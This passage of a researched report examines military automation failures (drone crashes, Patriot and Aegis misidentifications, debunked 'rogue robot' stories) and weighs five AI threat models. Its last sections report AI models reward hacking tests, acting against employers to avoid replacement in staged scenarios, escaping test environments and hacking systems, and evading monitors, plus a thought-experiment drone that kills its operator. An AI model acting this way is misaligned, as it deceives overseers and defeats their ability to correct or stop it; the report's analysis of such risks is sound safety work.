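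Lost links seem more relevant, since they occurred around the time of more than a quarter of the accidents the newspaper examined, but a link may fail because the aircraft is already failing. In November 2009 an armed Predator vanished 20 minutes after leaving Kandahar, and searchers gave up after two days. Five weeks later troops found the wreck by chance, seven miles from the base. A short circuit in an alternator cable had cut all the power, disabling the link and the transponder. If the wreck had not been found, the loss might have been mistaken for a runaway drone.

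The count also leaves out uncommanded behaviour that caused no damage. The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington in 2010 landed safely, so the cost of damage would not have put it in either class. Yet according to The Washington Post, the military almost had to shoot it down. The total therefore cannot serve as a count of uncommanded behaviour, because it includes accidents with other causes and omits incidents like this one.

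Even for ordinary crashes, a total means little without the number of hours flown. The usual measure is

crashes ÷ flight hours × 100,000.

The Nation's *The ‘Crash and Burn’ Future of Drone Warfare* reports that Air Force Predators flew 7,500 hours in 2001 and more than 70,000 a year about a decade later. Two Air Force drones crashed in 2001. If both were Predators, the rate was about 27 crashes per 100,000 hours, which would mean nearly 19 crashes in 70,000 hours. A year with 70,000 hours and ten crashes would therefore have five times as many crashes as 2001, but almost half the crash rate per hour.

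The Air Force's published accident rates fell. The Predator had 13.7 Class A accidents per 100,000 hours in its first dozen years and 4.79 from 2009. The Reaper's rate over the five years to 2014 was 3.17, compared with 1.96 for the F-16 fighter and 1.47 for the F-15. But in 2015 the Reaper's rate more than doubled, and 20 large Air Force drones had major accidents, the most in any year up to then.

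None of these figures is a rate of uncommanded behaviour, which would need a different denominator for each kind of failure. For a lost-link procedure, the denominator is the number of times a link failed for long enough to start the procedure. For the Watchkeeper's landing software, it is the number of landings. For Patriot, it is the number of friendly aircraft that passed within range, as the numbers from the 2003 war illustrate.

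Accident reports occasionally give part of such a denominator. In July 2008 a ground station lost power while its crews were flying three Predators over Afghanistan. When the power returned after several minutes, two of the drones were circling as programmed and the third had disappeared. Three aircraft are far too few to estimate a rate. The two successes also came to light only because the third drone disappeared, so procedures that worked every time would leave no such record.

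### What stays secret or unreported

The military classified the country and the details in 18 of the most serious crashes, and it withheld the dates and places of Class B accidents. The records that The Washington Post obtained did not cover the CIA, which then had about 30 armed drones. In June 2013 Army safety officials wrote that the Army's drones had crashed at ten times the rate of its crewed aircraft over the previous nine months, and that the true rate was higher because commanders were not reporting many of the accidents.

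The Pentagon did not routinely make accidents public afterwards. According to HeraldNet, it failed to disclose 10 of the 20 Air Force accidents in 2015, and it confirmed another five only after local officials had reported a crash or enemy fighters had posted pictures of the wreck. The public did not learn of the Reaper that came down in August 2025 until the accident board's report appeared a year later.

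American and British incidents dominate the record mainly because those countries publish more. Drone Wars UK, a research group, keeps a worldwide list of crashes by large military drones since 2007, which it calls "almost certainly not complete". The list has 19 entries for 2024 up to 24 June. Thirteen of the drones belonged to countries other than the United States. In 11 cases an enemy or somebody else shot the drone down, so the list covers more than accidents.

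Every entry on that list from 2018 to June 2024 that cites an official accident inquiry concerns an American or British aircraft. The rest depend mostly on press reports and social media, though some look highly relevant. In May 2023 a Ukrainian Bayraktar TB2, an armed drone made in Turkey, was "shot down after control lost" over Kyiv, and in August 2023 a Heron surveillance drone operated for Frontex, the EU's border agency, went down off Crete after losing its link. Each incident has only one line in the table, which is not enough to establish what the drone did or why.

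Elsewhere, an incident tends to become public when it harms another country. Canada investigated Flight 752 because 55 of its citizens died, Pakistan announced the arrival of the BrahMos, and Ukrainians recovered the wreck of the Okhotnik. If the Iranian missile crew had fired at an Iranian drone over empty desert instead of at Flight 752, the outside world would probably never have heard of it. South Africa and Japan investigated their own accidents, but South Africa could not have hidden nine deaths, nor Japan the loss of an American aircraft.

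The largest gap in the record is near misses. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, complained that the military would not release details of near misses involving its drones in the United States. Many must also go unrecorded because the people involved regard them as normal. Several drone pilots told investigators that they were so used to losing the link that they seldom worried until it had been gone for a few minutes. Patriot crews in 2003 ignored false missile tracks every day, and the public knows about those tracks largely because a television crew was in the room.

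Leaving out near misses affects the lessons as well as the numbers. Accidents show only which safeguards failed, so near misses are needed to learn which ones worked. The exception is American nuclear warning, where the Senate's investigators also counted the alarms that led to nothing. No comparable figure exists for how often air-defence crews correctly held fire.

### False and unconfirmed stories

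Some well-known incidents in popular lists of "rogue" military machines did not happen or have not been confirmed. In the best-known example, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a 2023 conference of the Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator, who had been stopping it from destroying its targets. When the drone began to lose points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to control it.

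Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, reports the Air Force's reply that it "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations". According to Gizmodo, the society then said that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The story can illustrate an argument about badly chosen rewards, but it is not an incident, and its outcome is not evidence for the argument because a person made it up.

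The rumour about SWORDS has more basis in fact. SWORDS was a small remote-controlled robot with a light machine gun, which the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007. The following April, The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) described a thwarted rebellion. It relied on Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of such equipment, who had told Popular Mechanics that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". In that remark, Fahey did not say that this happened in Iraq or that the gun pointed at anybody. Engadget's *Army brings armed robots home from Iraq over control issues* reported that the robots were on their way back, but later added that the Army had not officially withdrawn them.

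The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, called the story "an urban legend" but acknowledged three uncommanded movements, Gizmodo reported. The company said all three happened before the robot passed its safety certification in 2006. Foster-Miller had a product to defend, but an admission of three faults is more credible than a blanket denial would have been. Its vice president also told National Defense that senior Army leaders had safety concerns and kept the robots in fixed positions, in which case, he asked, "why not just put it on a tripod". The record therefore supports the claims that the robot had a few faults in development and that the Army was cautious, but not the claim that it attacked soldiers.

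A UN report from March 2021 led to the claim that an autonomous drone had hunted people for the first time, in Libya. A panel of experts wrote that government-aligned forces had pursued retreating fighters in 2020 with remotely piloted drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. The panel said the weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

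Rešlová's teaching case for the Red Cross, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints the passage with a commentary from The Verge, a technology news site. The Verge notes that the panel did not say outright that any Kargu-2 had killed someone without human supervision. It quotes one analyst who thought the report "heavily implies" autonomous use and another who said nobody knew. The Verge takes the panel's words "suffered significant casualties" to refer to the retreating troops, but they follow a sentence about that side's anti-aircraft missile systems and most naturally refer to those systems.

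More detail might not settle the matter. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observes that an autonomous drone looks like any other from the ground, and that even examining its insides may not reveal what it can do. Even if the boldest version is true and a Kargu-2 found and attacked a fighter by itself, its users had programmed it to do that. It would be an important event in the history of autonomous weapons, but it would count as uncommanded behaviour only if the drone attacked someone its users had not meant it to attack.

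Other errors arise because commentators write before investigators report. Three days after the F-15Es went down over Kuwait, New Lines Magazine described a "general consensus" that a Patriot was responsible, although it mentioned the rival account that a Kuwaiti fighter shot them down. A reader who saw only that article could classify the incident as AI-related.

Reference works can make mistakes of this kind last longer. In the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms connected with AI, *Incident 444* attributes the shootdown of the Tornado to the US Air Force's Patriot, and *Incident 445* attributes that of the F/A-18 to the US Navy's. The US Army operated both systems. The entries also call Patriot "an AI system", and an automatic classifier has listed AI as the main cause in each, although Patriot followed fixed criteria and the inquiries found much of the fault elsewhere.

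Sorting those two entries by service would show one fatal Patriot error for the Navy, one for the Air Force and none for the Army. That would reverse the comparison by Kahn and colleagues, because the Army, which had taught its crews to trust the system, would appear to have made no fatal errors.

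## What the record says about threat models for more autonomous AI

Programmers wrote the rules that Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx followed, so an engineer could in principle trace an error to the rule behind it. Developers train modern AI systems on examples instead, and Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that even the designers may be unable to read the rules that emerge. The older record can therefore test a threat model for AI only in the steps that do not depend on how developers built the software. For example, an operator who approves a bad recommendation makes the same mistake whether the recommendation came from a written rule or a trained network.

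Five threat models overlap with the record to very different degrees: brittle classification, human oversight that fails in practice, specification gaming, rapid escalation between automated forces, and an AI that pursues its own aims and resists control. How far the old accidents generalise also depends on why complex systems fail, which is still disputed.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

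Charles Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain the two properties that Perrow thought made a system prone to such accidents. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It has tight coupling if a change in one part rapidly affects the others, leaving little slack for recovery. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented.

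*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes how several failures combined at Three Mile Island. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid its warning light. Pressure rose until a relief valve opened. That valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

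A more hopeful line of research began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, as Karlene Roberts, one of its founders, recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. The Berkeley group studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other organisations that ran dangerous operations with few accidents. Researchers in this tradition say such organisations defer to experienced operators, learn from failures, and shift authority between the centre and the front line as the situation requires. Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot units had never met this standard.

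Dulac and colleagues criticise both schools. They think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds parts and therefore complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan, stopped the flow of coolant and partly melted the core. But designers can also remove a hazard, separate parts that need not interact, or limit the harm from causes they have not foreseen, as lifeboats do. Spreading out the guns at Lohatla would have limited the harm in the same way, without anyone needing to know which pin was going to break.

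They object that the Berkeley group studied organisations that were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, which gives them time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay its flights or send them elsewhere, but in war safety has to compete with other goals. Carrier operations are the best-known example of high reliability, yet in 2024 the Truman's carrier group shot down its own tanker while at war, which supports the objection.

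Perrow's theory fits some of the military incidents well. For example, nobody had planned for a ground command to reach the Fire Scout just as its lost-link routine was about to begin. The theory fits others badly because people already knew about the fault, as with Patriot's misclassified tracks and the Gettysburg's IFF. It is also hard to refute because it predicts accidents at unknown and possibly long intervals, so a decade without an accident does not count against it.

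A third explanation, from *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), is the way armed forces buy software. In the usual "waterfall" process, officials fix the requirements, contractors build to them, and operators try the system only near the end, when changes are expensive. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis, wanted the Aegis display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, and recalls "literally screaming at my boss" about it in the 1970s. Admiral Crowe asked for much the same feature after the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655.

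The same gap between builders and users contributed to a Patriot failure in 1991, when a battery did not intercept a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. A timing error made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for long without restarting it.

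Ding's evidence for the remedy is weaker than the evidence for the problem. It comes from a single success, the planning software that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The programmers worked closely with users and repaired the overloaded system within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was one mission, and a flight schedule is easier to correct than a missile launch.

If Perrow is right, some jobs should not go to AI, however good the engineering. On Ding's view, much depends on who gets to try the system and how early.

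### How much harm a failing weapon can do

Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applies Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons. He assumes that such a weapon usually works properly and asks how much damage it could do if it failed, before someone stopped it. This "damage potential" depends on the weapon's task, its surroundings and the time between failure and correction.

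He compares two weapons that home on radar signals. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself in the attack, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours and pick its own radar. If both had the same flaw, the Harpy would have far more opportunity to find a wrong target, though it could hit only one. A drone with that flaw that carried several missiles and chose its own targets could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

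Suppose that *k* drones share a flaw, that each has *m* missiles and would attack *r* wrong targets an hour, and that people need *t* hours to stop them. The number of wrong attacks is then

*k* × (the smaller of *rt* and *m*).

In an invented example, 100 drones carry four missiles each, and each drone makes four wrong attacks an hour, using one missile per attack. If people take two hours to stop them, the drones use all their missiles and make 400 wrong attacks. If people stop them within 15 minutes, they make 100. The example illustrates why Scharre worries less about the error rate of one weapon than about many copies failing together.

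He argues for keeping a person in each decision mainly because people make different mistakes, whereas copies of a program all make the same one. The 2003 war partly supports this. Two Patriot batteries made the same mistake about Lieutenant White's jet, but the commanders who saw false missiles on their screen the next day had learned to distrust the software and held their fire.

However, people can also make the same mistakes, either because of their training, as in the Patriot units, or because they listen to each other, as on the Vincennes. Differences between people help guard against this, but a military organisation can remove many of those differences.

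### Brittle classification

Brittle classification leads to harm when conditions change from those a system was designed for and the system mislabels an object without indicating any uncertainty. A weapon or its crew then acts on the label.

The record supports this model better than any other. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles also fitted a Tornado descending towards its base. The Watchkeeper's computer mistook cloud for a runway, and a Soviet satellite probably mistook sunlight for rocket exhaust. The first two errors led to a crash or a death, but Petrov stopped the third before it caused harm.

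The model does not explain every wrong identification. People made the wrong identifications on the Vincennes and near Tehran, and the gun at Lohatla was not identifying anything. Investigators have not established whether a person or a program first identified the Truman's tanker aircraft as a cruise missile.

Learned systems could classify objects better than Patriot did, because a trained network can also use images, while Patriot's computer had to work mainly from speed, height and flight path. Scharre noted in 2016 that AI already matched or beat people at recognising objects in pictures most of the time. The remaining errors are hard to predict, however. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston. It would do poorly on pictures of Russia or Germany because the landscapes differ, but would still give confident answers.

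Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, who expects this problem to persist. He argues that a real battlefield will always vary more than the data engineers use to build and test a system.

Repairs also work differently for trained networks. After the Tornado's loss, the RAF board could identify criteria that were too broad, and an engineer could narrow them. A trained network usually has no such criteria to edit, so developers have to retrain it and repeat the tests. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, blur this difference when they write that Patriot's algorithm was "trained on a data set". They are right that with narrower criteria, the system might miss a real missile that flew a little slower than expected or came from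 another angle.

An enemy can try to fool a classifier, for example by corrupting its training data or disguising objects. The record contains a good deal of jamming and some possible spoofing of navigation, but no confirmed case of an enemy tricking a weapon into attacking its own side. It is therefore a poor guide to how often attempts to deceive AI would succeed.

### Human oversight that fails in practice

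In this model, people keep the final decision while a machine does the routine work. They gradually lose the attention, skill, time or information they need to overrule it, and eventually they approve a mistake or fail to stop one.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. Mikey Dickerson, who founded the US government's digital service, describes it in an opinion piece for Military Times. The machine often halted with an obscure error message, and the operator had to press a key to continue. Operators did this dozens or hundreds of times a day, so they came to do it out of habit. Software faults led to six overdose accidents, three of them fatal. In one case the operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave the patient repeated overdoses.

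Ding reports a similar habit on the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The crew had regularly ignored fault notices because the displays were hard to interpret. When they switched the steering to backup mode, they became confused about which station controlled which propeller.

Bode and Watts make the most ambitious case for this model. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems, examined five shootdowns, including that of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and concluded that human control has sometimes become "meaningless" in two senses. During an engagement, operators may have too little time and understanding to deliberate. Over the decades, armed forces have also handed more and more tasks to machines, which has lowered expectations of what control involves. At least 89 armed forces use air-defence systems,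 and Bode and Watts fear that this everyday use is setting an unspoken standard for autonomous weapons while diplomats are still discussing an explicit one.

One argument is that operators have meaningful control only if they understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around them, and can question the machine's choice.

The Patriot crews of 2003 fell short on all three conditions. The other cases fit less well. Bode and Watts think the Iranian missile unit was operating in manual mode, since an airliner would not have matched the system's profile of a cruise missile. They also write that the Vincennes's equipment correctly showed Flight 655 descending, but the equipment showed it climbing. With that error corrected, the case still illustrates their second condition, because the crew misunderstood the situation despite having several minutes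 and accurate data, but it is not an example of a machine leaving people too little to do.

The claim about an unspoken standard is plausible but hard to test, because the main evidence for the standard is the practice that supposedly results from it. The Pentagon exempts supervised defensive weapons from its senior review, which suggests that at least one government considers this level of control normal. The five shootdowns were all chosen because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often operators' control works.

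Human intervention does sometimes work, even within seconds. On 17 April 1999 an American F-15E attacked what its crew believed was a mobile radar in Serbia, using a weapon that one of them steered by video from its nose. According to Scharre, the picture became clearer 12 seconds before impact and appeared to show a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. He had been guiding it throughout, whereas a person watching an automatic gun has to work out what is happening before acting.

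Some authors think requiring a person's approval can be the wrong remedy. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that pilots of the US Navy's F/A-18 keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies the aircraft more safely. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* makes the same argument about weapons that defend ships at superhuman speed. Both examples are convincing for narrow, well-tested tasks. But a catapult launch does not require anyone to decide whom to kill, and the Phalanx accidents happened in ship defence.

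AI could make oversight harder by labelling targets in ways that are difficult to check and by proposing many more of them. A Patriot operator could press a button to check whether a track was moving at the speed of a missile, but a neural network's label may not depend on any single figure, so the operator would need separate evidence, such as data from another sensor. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites reports that American forces used Maven, a targeting system containing Anthropic's model Claude, to strike Iran in 2026 at a pace human planners could not have sustained. If ten analysts divided 6,000 recommendations among themselves in a ten-hour shift, they would have one minute for each, about as long as the Patriot crew had to assess the Tornado by the British estimate.

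### Specification gaming

Specification gaming begins when designers give a system a goal or a score that only approximates what they want. The system searches for ways to achieve it and finds one that defeats their purpose.

Several of the older machines did exactly what their specifications required, but the specifications were bad. A homing torpedo could turn towards the loudest propeller even if that propeller belonged to the submarine that had fired the torpedo. The El Paso's Phalanx reportedly fired at wreckage that still moved like a threat. The Watchkeeper's formula for detecting a landing could be satisfied in mid-air if the aircraft's nose dropped fast enough.

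None of these machines gamed its specification, because none searched for a way to meet its criteria. The Watchkeeper lowered its nose to reach the correct approach path, and the false landing was a side effect. If an engineer had blocked that route to a false landing, the drone would not have searched for another. The record therefore supports the first half of this threat model, that people write specifications with loopholes, but contains no case of a machine searching for them.

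That difference could greatly change how often the holes matter. Suppose that one possible action in 10,000 satisfies the rule without doing what the designers want. A machine that takes one action without searching has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the hole. If a system considers 50,000 independent possibilities and takes the one with the best score, the chance that at least one hole is among them is

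1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 99.3 per cent.

If a loophole in the specification scores better than doing the task as intended, a system that searches for high-scoring behaviour will almost certainly exploit it. Decades without trouble from a simple machine are therefore weak evidence that a specification is good enough for such a system.

The closest thing to gaming in the record was done by people, in two cases where officials wanted competent crews but measured something easier. Hawley writes that Patriot training came to measure success by whether crews completed rote drills, so crews could pass without learning to question the computer. Ding describes Aegis tests in which the simulated threats came from a predictable area and aircraft leaving the range gave away the timing. Crews could guess much of what was coming, so a good result did not show that they could handle a surprise attack.

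### Rapid escalation between automated forces

This threat model requires an automated system on one side to react to something it has misread. A system on the other side then responds, and the first system treats the response as proof of an attack. The exchange escalates faster than leaders can follow.

In the best military example, an American F-16 fired on a friendly Patriot battery in 2003. From the battery's side, the missile would have looked like good evidence that the aircraft was hostile. Scharre reports that the missile destroyed the radar and killed nobody, and the exchange ended there. The false nuclear alarm of November 1979 led the United States to launch fighters, but the only known Soviet reaction was a letter from Brezhnev.

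Other incidents suggest that governments can absorb a serious accident. Pakistan protested when an Indian missile landed on its territory, and the Baltic states kept supporting Ukraine after Ukrainian drones crashed there. Scholars disagree about whether wars can start by accident. Ding cites an article by Dan Reiter whose title includes the claim that pre-emptive wars "almost never happen".

In all these cases, however, people stood between one side's machine and the other's, so the cases do not test what would happen without them. A simple model illustrates how much that could matter. Suppose each hostile-looking act provokes *a* responses on average, and people stop a share *s* of them. Each act then leads to *a*(1 − *s*) more. If this number is below 1, the exchange dies out after an average of

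1 ÷ (1 − *a*(1 − *s*))

acts, including the first. With *a* at 1.5 and people stopping half the responses, that is four acts. If they have time to stop only a quarter, each act leads to 1.125 more, and the exchange can keep growing. A modest loss of decision time could therefore turn a series of contained incidents into one that nobody contains.

The evidence for a fully automatic loop comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent in a few minutes. The first official report attributed the fall to a program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell, and to high-speed trading programs that reacted to it. Prosecutors later accused a trader in London of manipulating the market. The analyses that Scharre reviews differ on the cause but agree that automated trading at least made the fall worse.

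Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, and did so more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Scharre points out that nobody can impose a pause on two countries at war. The crash is good evidence that competing programs can trigger each other, but a missile launch cannot be undone, while share prices can recover within hours. Armed forces have more reason than traders to build in delays, though they also have more to lose by being slow.

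### How local the failures were

The worst predictions about military automation have not come true. No weapon in the record kept attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, the Phalanx guns fired short bursts, and the runaway drones killed nobody. People helped contain the harm, as did small magazines, short ranges and small fuel supplies. An autonomous weapon with more ammunition, range and fuel would lack some of those limits.

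Armed forces also corrected many of the faults. Torpedoes got devices to stop them circling, NORAD put check numbers on its messages, and the Reaper got a second generator. Brookings reports that Patriot crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode.

The Patriot rule still lets crews use automatic mode against ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, and according to the Army's manual they typically do. In 2003 the computer labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and White's jet a ballistic missile. Because the rule depends on the computer's label, it gives little protection when the label is wrong, and both aircraft would have needed some other safeguard.

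A gun system that defends American bases against rockets and mortar shells uses a better arrangement. According to Scharre, it automatically marks a no-fire zone around every friendly aircraft it tracks, and a person must still confirm each target. The machine does the precise tracking, and the person is there to handle cases the designers did not expect. Either check can fail without the other failing. Scharre relies on one operator's description rather than a record of how often the arrangement has worked.

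The Vincennes is the strongest case for trusting machines more, because Aegis had the right altitude and the crew went against it. But Aegis was not used to decide whether to shoot, and an automatic version might not have spared Flight 655. The task force's guidance labelled every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy, and a program with that instruction might have fired without anyone suggesting that the contact was a commercial flight.

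This history is encouraging about failures small enough to learn from. Engineers made most of the repairs after an accident, and they had years to improve a machine that stayed in service. AI developers often replace a model within months, so a lesson about one model may not apply to the next. Learning from accidents also doesn't work if the first accident is a catastrophe.

### An AI that resists control

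In the fifth threat model, an AI system acquires an aim that its developers did not intend. It can represent the people who supervise it and predict that they will correct it or switch it off. Because either would defeat its aim, it deceives them, evades them or stops them from intervening.

The few incidents that look like attempts to escape human control involved machines that had no representation of their operators, and so could not have planned to escape them. These include the Hellcat that turned towards Los Angeles, the Reaper that flew on towards the Afghan border, and the robots that newspapers said had rebelled. The drone in a widely shared story of 2023 did plan to escape its operator's control, and killed the operator, but it existed only in a thought experiment.

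One might conclude that AI is unlikely to resist control, since armed forces have used automatic weapons for eight decades without a single real case. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence, provides a way to check this. Let *R* be the claim that advanced AI will resist control, and let *E* be the record, with no such case in it. Then

odds of *R* after seeing *E* = odds of *R* before × P(*E* if *R* is true) ÷ P(*E* if *R* is false).

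The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Whether *R* is true or false, the record should contain no machine that resisted its operators, because a torpedo or a Patriot battery could not have done so, whatever a more capable system might do later. The probability of finding no such machine is therefore close to 1 in both cases, and so is the ratio. Someone who thought *R* had a 10 per cent chance of being true should still think so after reading about every incident from 1944 to 2026.

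Small doubts about the assumption barely affect the result. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that some weapon in the record was capable of resisting without anyone knowing, and that if *R* is true, such a weapon would have visibly resisted half the time. The ratio becomes 1 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995, which lowers a probability of 10 per cent to 9.95 per cent. The Kargu-2 drones used in Libya in 2020 do not change this, because although they may have been able to recognise a target, that is a much simpler ability than predicting what an operator will do and planning around it.

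The same arithmetic applies when people cite runaway drones as a warning of rebellious AI. A drone with a broken radio link would fly on for a while whether or not *R* is true, so the record supports neither side.

The record does have some bearing on whether people could stop a system that resisted. Safeguards often failed even though nothing was trying to defeat them, and a system that understood them would presumably be harder to stop than a drone with a software fault. But people eventually brought down the Reaper and the Okhotnik by force, and an AI that depends on physical equipment would be vulnerable in the same way.

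### Evidence from recent AI systems

Evidence that could change the likelihood ratio has to come from systems that can plan and can represent the people who oversee them. AI laboratories and research institutes have been producing such evidence since at least 2025. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that leading models had cheated on tests by exploiting the scoring. This is specification gaming in the full sense, including the search that the older machines lacked. The same month Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which models from several developers sometimes acted against their employer in staged scenarios to avoid being replaced.

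Some incidents in 2026 occurred outside staged scenarios. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems.

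These are clear examples of uncommanded behaviour by modern AI, but they do not all support the fifth model equally. An agent might leave a test environment to finish its assigned task, which would be specification gaming, or to avoid control, which would be resistance. If such incidents are twice as likely in a world where advanced AI will resist control as in one where it won't, they should raise a 10 per cent estimate of the chance of resistance to about 18 per cent. The factor of two is only an example, and people who agree about the incidents can reasonably disagree about it, but unlike with the military record, there is no reason to expect a ratio of 1.

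Other findings concern what AI could do if it did resist. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that recent models evaded a monitor of their actions more often than earlier ones when researchers told them to escape from weak simulated test environments. Because the models were following instructions, this is evidence that they can evade monitoring, but not that they are inclined to. The report also bears on the second threat model, since the institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without producing reasoning that an overseer can read.

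There is also hopeful evidence. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained an older model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the model's score, but the model did no better on separate audits. The Navy had much the same problem with Aegis crews who could guess when the next simulated attack was coming.
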